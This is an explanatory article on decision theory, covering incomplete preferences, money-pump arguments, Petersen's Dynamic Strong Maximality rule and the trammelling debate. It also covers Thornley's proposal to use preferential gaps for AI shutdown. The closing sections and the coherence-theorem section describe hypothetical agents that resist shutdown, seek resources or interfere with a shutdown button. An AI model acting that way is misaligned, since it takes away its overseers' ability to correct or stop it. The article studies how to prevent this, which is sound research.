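# Petersen's invulnerable incomplete preferences and the trammelling debate

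## Incomplete preferences and the argument that they can be exploited, up to mid-2023

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. The main argument against such preferences is that they expose the agent to a money pump, a sequence of choices that leaves it with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. In August 2023 Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump if it follows a suitable choice rule. His theorems set off a dispute about "trammelling", the worry that such an agent will end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. AI researchers took an interest because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI agents that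 do not resist shutdown.

### Preferential gaps

Decision theorists usually define preference and indifference using a single relation, liking one option at least as much as another. An agent prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but doesn't like Y at least as much as X. It is indifferent between them if it likes each at least as much as the other. Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If neither is true, the agent has a preferential gap between the two options.

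Indifference and a gap can look the same in an agent's choices, since in both cases the agent might pick either option. A small improvement to one option distinguishes them. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in law (A) and a career in forestry (B) and prefers neither. If the law career paid a few hundred dollars more a year (A+), an indifferent person would prefer it to forestry. A person with a gap would prefer A+ to A but still have no preference between A+ and B. They would also have no preference between B and A−, the law career with a small pay cut.

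Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, includes this robustness in his definition of a gap. He points out that otherwise one could relabel all of an ordinary agent's indifferences as gaps without changing how easy the agent is to exploit.

Expected utility theory gives every outcome a number and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Any two numbers can be compared, so the theory can't represent an agent with incomplete preferences. Robert Aumann doubted the completeness axiom as early as 1962, in a paper on utility theory without it. In one of his examples, which Gustafsson repeats, a drinker prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely to come up, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which the preference flips, and there may instead be a range in which the drinker has no preference.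 *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) also calls the axiom "normatively dubious".

### Pumps that force and pumps that only tempt

The oldest money pump exploits preferences that run in a circle, rather than gaps in preferences. In a story from 1955 that Gustafsson retells, a professor prefers job contract R to P, Q to R, and P to Q. The professor starts with P, and a dean charges $20 for each swap, first to R, then to Q, then back to P. The professor prefers each new contract to the last, so accepts every swap and ends up with the original contract, having paid $60.

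A professor who knew the offers in advance could do better. If the professor still prefers P− (contract P minus a fee) to Q, and R to P−, they would swap Q for P− at the third offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with P−, which they like less than R, so they take R and decline the second offer.

Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that an agent can be exploited even if it looks ahead. His exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. If the agent refuses the first offer, it can predict that it will accept the next two and end with Q. If it accepts the first offer, it will get R, then Q, then P−. It prefers P− to Q, so its foresight leads it to accept the first offer and end with a loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later found a version in which the agent pays at the first step. The agent can first take P− or go on, then take Q or go on,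 and finally choose between R and P. It would take R at the last step, so it would take Q at the second, so it takes P− at the first, although it could have had P without paying. Gustafsson calls this kind of money pump "forcing" because the agent's preferences require each step.

The money pumps against preferential gaps are weaker, because the agent may make the trades that leave it worse off but doesn't have to. In the souring pump, which goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang, the agent starts with A and knows that it will be offered B in exchange for A and then, if it accepts, A− in exchange for B. It has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so it may accept both offers. It would then hold A−, even though it prefers A and could have kept it.

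In the sweetening pump, the agent also starts with A and is offered B, but the later offer is A+ in exchange for B. Since the agent does not prefer B to A, it may well decline and keep A, and then it never gets the offer of A+. It loses nothing, but it misses a gain it could have had by accepting both trades.

Both pumps are non-forcing because the agent's preferences permit the losing steps but do not require them. In the souring pump, the agent can keep A, or swap once and stop at B, and neither choice conflicts with its preferences. Gustafsson grants that this makes the souring pump a bad business plan, since the exploiter may only manage to trade away B for A. To show that the preferential gap itself is irrational, he needs a pump in which the agent's preferences require the losing steps.

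### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

He gets there by asking which of the two swaps in the souring pump was the mistake. He assumes that ending up with A− when one could have kept A is an irrational sequence of choices. If the agent's preferences and beliefs are in order, an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, because an agent can only make individual choices and cannot choose the sequence as a whole. Swapping B for A− cannot be the mistake, because by then A is gone and the agent does not prefer B to A−.

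Gustafsson relies here on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. The lost chance of A is therefore irrelevant to the later choice between A− and B, so the mistake must be the first swap, A for B. Gustafsson adds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the first swap was a mistake even if the agent would have stopped at B. His argument implies a precautionary rule that an agent should never give up A in order to face a choice between A− and B.

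The rule keeps the agent out of the souring pump. It also makes a forcing pump possible. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, and B− slightly worse than B, with differences too small to close the gap between the A's and the B's. The agent faces up to four choices, in this order:

1. take A−, or go on;
2. take A−−, or go on;
3. take B, or go on;
4. take A, or take B−.

Working backwards from the end shows what the agent will choose. At step 4 it has no preference and might take either option. Going on at step 3 therefore risks B−, and the best possible result is A, which the agent does not prefer to B. By the rule of precaution, it takes B. Step 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, and again the agent might take either. Going on at step 1 risks A−− and offers nothing that the agent prefers to A−, so it takes A− immediately, even though A was available at step 4.

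The argument also assumes that the agent must reason backwards, at least from points it can reach without irrational choices. It assumes that a gap that survives small losses on one side must survive them on the other, and that preferences are irrational if there is even one possible situation in which they force the agent to pay for what it could have had free. Each of these premises can be disputed, but the argument depends most on Separability. If an agent knows it will break the tie between A− and B in favour of B, it seems to have nothing to fear from swapping A for B, yet the rule of precaution forbids the swap. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument would fail if the agent's own tie-breaking habit could make it irrational to take A− later. He rules this out by Separability, which he defends in a separate chapter against "resolute choice", the view that an agent can rationally stick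 to a plan it made earlier.

The outcome matters a good deal because his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, the other basic axioms of expected utility theory, all assume completeness.

### "There are no coherence theorems"

For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers had drawn a stronger conclusion from similar arguments. They held that certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (strategies worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none) unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Since they assumed that advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies, they concluded that it will look like an expected utility maximiser, and so will seek resources and resist shutdown, as many expect such a maximiser to do. In *There are no coherence theorems*, published in February 2023, Thornley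 (2023) objected that no such theorem exists.

He went through the candidates. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, assumes completeness and does not involve dominated strategies. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem likewise concern when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, not what happens to an agent without one. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it does not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

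Thornley answered the remaining arguments, the money pumps, with a simple rule: the agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the souring pump, an agent that has given up A for B will refuse A−, which it likes less than A. Since it has no preference between B and A−, refusing doesn't leave it with an option it likes less.

He also argued that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and that the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent passed up X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It would not have passed up X if both were worse than X. To make the agent act against its preferences, the policy would have to rule out Y as worse than X and leave only Z, which the agent likes less than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity,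 so the agent would not have passed up X.

The same policy blocks Gustafsson's four-step pump. An agent that turns down B at step 3 will take A at step 4, not B−. If it has turned down A− at step 1, it will not take A−− at step 2. Continuing is therefore safe, and the agent has no need to take precautions. In a footnote to *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley accepts that this policy violates Separability, but notes that the AI argument needs a different version of the principle from Gustafsson's. Gustafsson's version concerns what rationality requires, while the AI argument is a prediction, so it needs the claim that advanced agents will in fact ignore the branches they have left behind. Thornley sees no reason to expect that of an agent that would be better protected if it remembered them.

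The policy as first worded does not stop an agent in the sweetening pump from keeping A at the first offer, because the agent has not turned anything down yet. In his proof, Thornley words the policy slightly differently, so that the agent avoids outcomes worse than some option available at the start. If "available" covers whatever a series of choices can reach, then A+ was available and the policy rules out keeping A. This reading makes the policy a rule about whole plans, the form Petersen later gave his own policy.

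Many readers objected first to the title. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* had used "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result on which an agent that is not "shooting itself in the foot" in some sense must be coherent in some matching sense. Many results meet that standard. One critic gave an example: if an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no cycle of switches can drain it of money, then its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but an agent with a price for every switch already has no gaps in its preferences, as the critic had acknowledged. More generally, he replied that people may use the term broadly as long as they don't rely on the broad version in an argument that needs the narrow one. This seems right, though it also means that the title depends on a definition, and that the post's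 substance is its argument about completeness.

The assumption of foresight is easier to challenge, because real agents seldom know what offers are coming. The policy can also go wrong when chance is involved. Suppose an agent turns down Y for a lottery that it prefers, and the lottery yields a prize worse than Y. Taken literally, the policy forbids the agent to keep the prize, even if the only alternative is worse still. Comparing plans by how they looked when the agent chose, rather than by how they turned out, fixes this problem.

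The most serious objection was that an agent that always refuses A− after giving up A acts, from then on, just as if it preferred B to A−, so it is unclear why this should count as a policy about choices and not a change of preference. Critics added that an agent with a long enough history will have turned down so many options that those refusals determine nearly every new choice, and its preferences will look complete to an observer. Thornley replied that agents can have many gaps in their preferences without pursuing dominated strategies, and that such agents may behave quite differently from expected utility maximisers. He had not shown how differently they would behave, or for how long.

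### Wentworth's committees and the case for a contract

In an earlier essay, "Why Subagents?", John Wentworth had also described an agent with incomplete preferences. It prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. The agent behaves like a committee of two, one member who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, each with a veto over any trade. Wentworth argued that, for a finite set of options, a large enough committee that acts only by unanimous consent can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. His real-world example was a financial market, which is hard to exploit but in general has no single utility function, because what it will trade depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

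The committee trades only for something it prefers to what it has. This rule protects it in the souring pump, where it keeps A. But *There are no coherence theorems* notes that the rule fails in the sweetening pump, where the committee also keeps A and so never reaches A+. Similarly, a sceptic in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that systems that optimise have an obvious reason to avoid preferences that depend on the path they took, because such preferences make them pass up free gains.

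By June 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind. In "Why Not Subagents?" he and David Lorell argued that the committee members would do better to strike a deal. Suppose one member loves mushrooms and the other loves anchovies. Half the time they are given a mushroom pizza (A) and offered a swap for an anchovy pizza (B). The other half of the time they are given B and offered a swap for a better mushroom pizza (A+). If each member can veto a swap, the mushroom lover blocks the first and the anchovy lover blocks the second, so they end up with A half the time and B half the time. If they commit beforehand to accepting both swaps, they get B half the time and A+ half the time, which gives them anchovy as often as before and better mushroom pizzas.

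The odds can also be uneven. If A turns up 80% of the time and B 20%, the members can accept every swap of B for A+ and a quarter of the swaps of A for B. They end with B in 20% of cases, as before, A+ in 20% and A in 60%. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* later made the general argument that, with the right probabilities, an agent can keep the probability of B fixed while shifting some probability from A to A+.

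After such a deal, the agent makes trades that it used to refuse because of its preferential gap. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an agent with gaps has a standing incentive to complete its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* summarises their case as the claim that an agent that keeps its gaps will play strictly dominated strategies.

Thornley replied that they had tested only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto applied to each swap separately. The pizza example supports this. With even odds there are four plans: accept both swaps, accept only the first, accept only the second, or refuse both. Refusing both is the only plan the agent likes less than another, since it prefers accepting both. An agent that compared whole plans would avoid refusing both without any contract, and could still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy.

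## Petersen's rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, August 2023

Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* as a reply to Wentworth and Lorell. He wanted a choice rule that protects an agent with preferential gaps in every finite decision tree, including trees with chance events.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An invulnerable agent is both. Opportunism implies unexploitability, so he spends most of his effort proving opportunism.

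### Consistency without transitivity

X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means that it prefers X to Y, and X ~ Y means that it is indifferent between them. Decision theorists usually require ≽ to be transitive, meaning that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. This requirement can be too strong for an agent with preferential gaps, because it can force a comparison the agent has no basis for.

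Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives the example of a teacher who knows three students' scores only as ranges:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher ranks one student above another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob overall, since Ann is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, since each is clearly better than the other in one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, which the scores don't seem to support.

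The example is a delicate one. If the teacher had called Ann and Carol equal, she would have had Ann ≻ Bob ~ Carol ~ Ann, a circle with a strict preference in it. Bradley's substitute for transitivity rules out exactly such circles. It is called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who introduced it in 1976:

If X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

Suzumura consistency means that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. An agent meets this condition if and only if someone could fill in all the gaps in its preferences and get a complete, transitive ranking that keeps every preference it already has. If a Suzumura-consistent agent's preferences have no gaps, they are transitive.

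### Choosing once

The usual rule for rational choice, Optimality, is to pick an option that one likes at least as much as every other. If the only options are A and B and there is a gap between them, neither qualifies, so the agent could not choose. The standard fix is Maximality, which is to pick any option to which no other is preferred.

Bradley thinks Maximality is too lenient. Applied to the three students, it permits choosing Ann or Carol, because nobody ranks above Carol. But Carol is exactly as good as Bob, and Bob is ruled out. Bradley's principle is that a rule should permit both of two equally good options or neither. His own rule, Strong Maximality, therefore works by repeated elimination. The agent drops every option to which another is preferred, then every option it finds exactly as good as a dropped one, and repeats the second step until nothing more goes. Formally, for a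 set of options S:

X is strongly maximal in S if and only if there are no Y and Z in S such that Y ≻ Z and a chain of indifferences within S links X to Z.

The chain can have length zero, in which case Z is X itself. For the students, the procedure leaves only Ann. Bradley proves that, for finite sets, it always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. He also proves that Strong Maximality and Maximality coincide when preferences are transitive, as they are in the two money pumps.

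### Adding the past

Strong Maximality alone does not stop the souring pump. An agent that has swapped A for B and now faces a choice between B and A− finds both acceptable. Petersen therefore adds a second condition, which makes the rule Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM. Let P(n) be the set of plans available at point n in the tree. A plan p is permissible at n if and only if:

(a) p is strongly maximal in P(n); and

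(b) there is no earlier point m, and no plan q that was strongly maximal in P(m), such that q ≻ p.

The second condition in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares a plan with "any other such plan". This has to include plans that are no longer available, although the wording could mean only those that still are. If unavailable plans were excluded, A could not count against A− once it had been traded away, and the money pump would still work.

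In the souring pump, the agent can plan to end with A, B or A−. It rules out A− at the start because it prefers A. If it swaps A for B, condition (a) allows both B and A− at the next step. But condition (b) rules out A− because A was available earlier, so the agent stops at B.

In the sweetening pump, the possible outcomes are A, B and A+. Condition (a) rules out A at the first step because the agent prefers A+. The agent must therefore trade A for B, after which it may keep B or trade it for A+. It might not get A+, but it cannot end with A when A+ was available.

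DSM also stops Gustafsson's four-step forcing pump. The only strongly maximal results in that tree are A and B, so taking A− at step 1 is not permissible. Condition (b) makes it safe to continue, as Thornley's policy did.

All this assumes the agent knows the tree. An agent that doesn't know about the later offer of A+ may keep A and regret it. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences who was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.

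### What the propositions establish

Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should treat its own future choices, so Petersen proves separate results for different kinds of agent.

A short-sighted agent considers only the choice in front of it. Proposition 1 shows that if its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it applies Strong Maximality at each step, no forcing pump works on it under certainty. To force such an agent into a loss, an exploiter would have to lead it through a series of preferred trades to something it likes less than what it started with, and Suzumura consistency rules out that cycle. The agent needs neither foresight nor DSM to avoid forcing pumps, but non-forcing pumps can still work on it.

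A naive agent looks ahead and starts on the plan it likes best, without asking whether it will stick to it. Proposition 2 shows that, under certainty, a naive agent using DSM never has reason to abandon a permissible plan and never comes to accept a plan it earlier ruled out. The proof for transitive preferences has two parts. First, if a plan is permissible now and the agent follows it to a later point, the options there are a subset of the earlier ones. No option at either point is preferred to the plan, so it is still permissible. Second, if a plan was ruled out earlier, the agent preferred some other plan to it. Because there are finitely many plans, moving from each plan to one the agent prefers eventually leads to a plan to which none is preferred. That plan was strongly maximal and preferred to the original, so condition (b) still excludes the original later. It follows that the agent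 can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others.

With intransitive preferences, condition (b) must be read more broadly, to exclude any plan that Strong Maximality would have dropped earlier, even if only indirectly, as it drops Carol.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them. This method fails when the agent has no preference at a later step, because it can't predict what it will do there. Rabinowicz proposed a "splitting procedure" for such ties in 1995. The agent splits the problem into one version for each tied option, solves each version as if it were certain to take that option, and then compares the solutions. In the souring pump, if the agent assumes it would later take A−, it should keep A. If it assumes it would later stay with B, it may keep A or swap. Neither solution ends with A−.

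Proposition 4 shows that splitting combined with plain Strong Maximality does not guarantee opportunism. In Bradley's student example, suppose an agent can choose Carol now or go on to choose between Ann and Bob. Working backwards, it predicts that it would choose Ann over Bob. It has no preference between Carol and Ann, so it may choose Carol. But among all three, Strong Maximality permits only Ann. The agent misses this because its backward reasoning removes Bob before his tie with Carol can count against her. Proposition 5 shows that an agent that uses splitting and applies DSM in its backward reasoning does reach a strongly maximal outcome under certainty.

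Resolute agents stick to their original plan, so they avoid dominated plans by not choosing one at the start. Petersen therefore gives no separate proof for them.

### Chance events

To extend the results to uncertainty, Petersen represents the agent by one set of probabilities and many utility functions. The agent likes one plan at least as much as another if every one of those functions gives it at least as high an expected value. For a utility function u, the value of a plan p at a chance event is

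V(p) = Σᵢ Pr(i | p) · u(pᵢ),

where i runs over the possible outcomes of the event and pᵢ is the part of the plan that applies after i. He calls this assumption Material Planning. A second assumption, Preference Stability, is that the agent's preferences between the same continuations do not change as it moves through the tree.

Proposition 3 extends the result for naive agents to chance events, but it needs a third assumption, that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This ensures that improving what happens after one outcome improves the whole plan, because the change cannot make that outcome less likely. The assumption fails if, for example, a predictor puts a large prize in a transparent box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the prize, to leave a smaller one behind. A naive agent would plan to leave the small prize and then take both.

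Proposition 6 drops this third assumption for sophisticated agents that use DSM. Such an agent makes no plan that it would later abandon. It may still end up with less than an agent that could bind itself in advance, but so may a sophisticated agent with complete preferences. The proposition shows that gaps in an agent's preferences add no new source of inconsistency.

DSM is a rule about whole plans, which also matters under uncertainty. In the pizza example from "Why Not Subagents?", DSM forbids only the plan of refusing both swaps, so plans that refuse just one are permissible. An agent that waited to see which pizza it got and then picked any permissible plan might refuse whichever swap it was offered, in effect following the forbidden plan. To get the benefit of the theorem, it has to settle on a plan beforehand or break ties in a way that has the same effect.

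### Is looking back a cost?

DSM violates Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational now depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent choosing between B and A− may take A− if it started with B, but not if it gave up A to reach that choice.

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), the economist Peter Hammond reworks a theorem he first published in 1988. He assumes that, at every point in every finite decision tree, the outcomes an agent's behaviour may lead to are exactly those it would find acceptable in a single choice among all the outcomes still feasible. He also assumes that at least one feasible outcome is always acceptable. From these assumptions he derives that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

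Completeness comes largely from Hammond's definitions. He counts an agent that may choose either of two options as indifferent between them, so his framework cannot express a preferential gap. His derivation of transitivity then rules out gap-like behaviour. Suppose an agent may choose either option from A and B, and either from B and A−, but only A from A and A−. What may it choose from all three?

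- It may not choose A−. If it could take B or go on to a choice between A and A−, it would have to take A− where only A is acceptable.
- It may not choose B. If it could take A or go on to a choice between B and A−, it would be allowed to go on, and would then be allowed to take A− as well.
- It may not choose A. If it could take A− or go on to a choice between A and B, it would be allowed to go on, and would then be allowed to take B as well.

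No acceptable option is left, which contradicts the assumption that there always is one. DSM avoids this contradiction at the second step, because an agent that has passed up A may no longer take A−.

Defenders of Separability can say it is the wrong thing to give up, since nothing the agent does now can bring A back. Hammond likewise lets the agent revise its plan at every point, so an earlier plan is not binding in itself. In practice, the agent must also remember what it turned down. And if it gives up A by mistake and can then choose only between A− and something worse, condition (b) rules out both. DSM then needs a fallback, and plain Strong Maximality is the obvious one.

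Petersen answers that condition (b) only breaks ties. It never makes the agent choose against its preferences, because any permissible plan must also be strongly maximal at the time. DSM therefore differs from the more demanding form of resolute choice, which may require an agent to carry out a plan when it would now prefer something else. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related objection that even Gustafsson's far-sighted agents all obey Separability.

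Petersen has the stronger case, at least on exploitation. Separability is most plausible when violating it would mean choosing something the agent likes less, which DSM never requires. Using the principle against gaps means applying it where the agent's current preferences leave the choice open, and it is unclear why the past should not decide those cases. Gustafsson offers independent arguments against resolute choice, but an agent can follow DSM without being resolute in that stronger sense. Someone who accepts Separability on other grounds can still conclude that gaps are irrational, but can no longer claim that an agent with gaps is bound to be exploited.

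### Arguments that DSM does not answer

Some arguments against incomplete preferences involve no trades, so a rule about sequences of choices can't block them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, given a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both the independence axiom and a dominance principle, which requires an agent that prefers one lottery to another to prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Suppose an agent judges results on two scales and prefers one result to another only if it does better on both. A coin toss between results scoring (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an average of (5, 5), so an agent that compares averages prefers it to a sure (4, 4). Yet it prefers neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) to (4, 4). Petersen compares expected values in this way, so his agents can have such preferences.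 A defender could reply that the toss is better on average on both scales, so the dominance principle should be rejected, but the theorems on money pumps don't provide that argument.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that an agent who prefers bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds will sometimes pay to avoid learning a fact, because it knows that its preference between two bets will reverse whatever it learns. This newer money pump does not apply to DSM agents, because it assumes complete and transitive preferences throughout. One step requires the agent to compare a bet on one proposition with a bet on another after learning that exactly one of the two is true, so the proof fails for an agent with a preferential gap between those bets. Elga and Gustafsson leave incomplete preferences to Gustafsson's book and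 to his forthcoming paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*.

### The journal version

Petersen has since developed the work into a paper for the journal *Theory and Decision*, "Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom", which Petersen's website lists as forthcoming. In the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Petersen contrasts Aumann's doubts about completeness with the common view that rational agents must be dynamically consistent, and notes that the two can conflict even when an agent's preferences never change.

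The 2023 essay offered one rule and showed that it was sufficient, while the paper characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for its purpose. The essay already comes close to this under certainty. With transitive preferences, DSM leaves every undominated outcome reachable, so a rule that allowed any further outcome would allow a dominated one.

The other change is that the paper deals with incomplete but transitive preferences. The essay required only Suzumura consistency, and the abstract of a University of Oxford talk on the same topic, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, likewise claims a consistent rule "without imposing transitivity". Assuming transitivity gives up some generality, but it reduces Strong Maximality to ordinary Maximality and removes the problem that Bradley's students pose for backward reasoning.

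## Whether the agent ends up acting as if its preferences were complete

DSM makes an agent refuse some options that it has no preference against, such as A− once it has given up A for B. Over a long series of choices, such refusals could accumulate until the agent chooses as an agent with complete preferences would. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. It matters for AI safety because Thornley's proposal relies on preferential gaps to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, and the gaps can't do this if the agent's choices no longer reflect them.

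Thornley had already worked out when an agent would act as if its preferences were complete under his own policy, which forbids choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. The agent's preferences become "functionally complete" once it has turned down, for every pair of options with a preferential gap between them, something it prefers to one of the pair. He thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

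### Agents that know their decision tree

In a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur if the agent knows its decision tree, or at least has probabilities for what it may contain. The argument uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory, and the choices the agent actually makes. If an agent with a gap between A and B picks A, it isn't obliged to pick A the next time. If the agent foresees the second choice, every plan still ends in A or B, and DSM permits all of them.

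A harder case is an agent that can take A now or go on to a choice between B and A−. There are five ways to complete its ranking of the three options, with B above A, level with A, between A and A−, level with A−, or below both. If the agent goes on and heads for B, its behaviour fits only the first two rankings, both of which put B above A−. From then on, an observer can predict its choices by treating it as preferring B to A−. Petersen and Chen accept this, but they deny that the agent has lost anything in the process. A− was never a permissible result, because A was available from the start.

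They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can tell which it will reach. But it still picked its direction arbitrarily, and an arbitrary choice is all they wanted from the agent.

If the agent finishes one tree and then meets another, the second is treated as a continuation of the first. If the agent had given that continuation some probability, its plan already covers it.

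### When new options appear

This argument doesn't work for an agent that is unaware of part of its tree, because it can't have planned for options it never considered. Suppose the agent knows only of A and B, picks B, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. It has no preference between B and A−, but it passed up A, which it prefers to A−. To avoid ending up with less than it could have had, it must keep B.

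An agent that had known about A− from the beginning would also have kept B, but Petersen counts only the unaware agent as trammelled. The agent with full knowledge faced one decision among three options, and A− was ruled out from the start. The unaware agent faced two decisions, and B became mandatory in the second because of the option it had passed up in the first.

To cover such cases, Petersen extends DSM to a rule called Global-DSM. After the tree has grown, the agent may choose an option if and only if:

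(i) DSM permits it in the new tree, starting from where the agent now stands; and

(ii) DSM permits it at the start of the combined tree, which is the old tree with the new one attached at the point the agent has reached.

The rule ignores what the agent would have discovered on branches it didn't take. For instance, if taking A would also have led to B+, counting B+ would rule out B and might leave the agent with no option it was allowed to choose.

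Proposition 7 shows that no trammelling occurs if the tree grows but contains no new outcomes. If the agent picks B over A and then finds that it can go on to another choice between A and B, both are still permissible. The proof relies on a property of DSM called set contraction, by which an option permissible in a larger set stays permissible in any smaller set that contains it. So an option that was permissible at the outset stays permissible as long as the agent can still reach it.

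For cases with new outcomes, Petersen requires preferences to be transitive. Bradley's example of a teacher ranking students shows why. If the teacher knows only of Ann and Carol, whom she leaves unranked, she may pick Carol. If she then discovers Bob, whom she ranks equal to Carol but below Ann, Strong Maximality permits only Ann, who is no longer available. An agent with complete preferences would avoid this mistake, because every way of completing the teacher's ranking puts Ann above Carol.

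Proposition 8 shows that if the agent's preferences are transitive, its choice stays open whenever the available options are mutually incomparable and it prefers nothing to any of them. Petersen then sorts the options into comparability classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two options in different classes. Proposition 9 shows that however the tree grows, choice is guaranteed to stay open among at least as many options as there are classes. These are the best options in each class. The agent prefers nothing in the same class to them and can't compare them with anything outside it, so no option it has passed up can ever rule them out.

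Suppose there are three classes of five strictly ranked options each. The guarantee covers three of the fifteen options. Each of the three pairs of classes contains 25 pairs of options, so the agent starts with 75 gaps. Only the three gaps between the best options are certain to survive. For each of the other 72, some sequence of discoveries could remove it. For example, if the agent passes up the best option in one class for the best in another, it can no longer take the second-best option in the first class.

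Petersen describes the result as an upper bound on trammelling, though it is more exactly a modest lower bound on the number of options that stay open. It shows that Thornley's condition for functional completeness can never be met if there are two or more classes, because the agent can't have turned down anything it prefers to the best options. But an agent may seldom be offered the best options of several classes at once, and among middling options it could end up acting as if it had no preferential gaps.

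Proposition 9 applies only if comparability is transitive, since otherwise the classes don't exist. Ordinary preferential gaps often violate this condition. Someone who can't choose between law and forestry might still choose law if it paid a million dollars more. They could then compare the better-paid law career with both of the original careers, but not the original careers with each other, so Proposition 9 would not apply to them. The proposition also requires each class to have a best member, and there is none if the agent always prefers more of something and there is no limit to how much it could get. Petersen's own illustration fits the assumption of separate classes better. Each option has two features, s and c. The agent can compare two options only if they have the same s, and it then prefers the one with more c.

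Petersen acknowledges that his case for agents that know their decision tree is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem, though he thinks sceptics can also apply the formal results to known trees. He leaves out trees that combine unawareness with chance events. He also does not give a full account of choice under unawareness, which he says the literature lacks even for agents with complete preferences.

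### Wentworth's objection

A couple of months later, Wentworth replied in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that Petersen had defined trammelling in a way that made the result useless. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. He argued that this only "frontloads" the trammelling. If an agent's preferences gradually became complete, he said, people would still call that trammelling even if they couldn't predict which complete preferences it would end up with.

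Wentworth applied this to shutdown. Suppose an agent has two permissible plans, one in which someone presses its shutdown button and one in which nobody does. If it picks the second and carries it out, it may actively stop its operators from pressing the button. He argued that safety depends on what the agent does, so it doesn't help that the other plan was also permissible at the start.

Petersen replied that he used "trammelling" to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options, and that picking a plan doesn't shrink this set. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if offered the same three again, so its choice doesn't show that it prefers B. Permissibility matters because it shows which options the agent doesn't mind choosing between. If several options are permissible for an agent with complete preferences, they have equal utility, so every lottery over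 them has the same expected utility and the agent gains nothing by changing the odds. Petersen suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences likewise has no reason to shift probability from one permissible outcome to another, for example by interfering with the button.

This is weaker than it sounds, because an agent with no preference for interfering may still interfere. Suppose an agent has two utility functions. One gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 0, and the other does the reverse. If A and B are equally likely, doing nothing has an expected value of 5 on both functions. If the agent gives up 1 unit of utility on each function to raise the chance of A to 90%, the expected value is 8 on the first and 0 on the second. Neither option is better on both functions, so DSM permits the agent to interfere. Petersen agreed that permissibility isn't enough for safe shutdown, and said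 that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to rule out this kind of behaviour.

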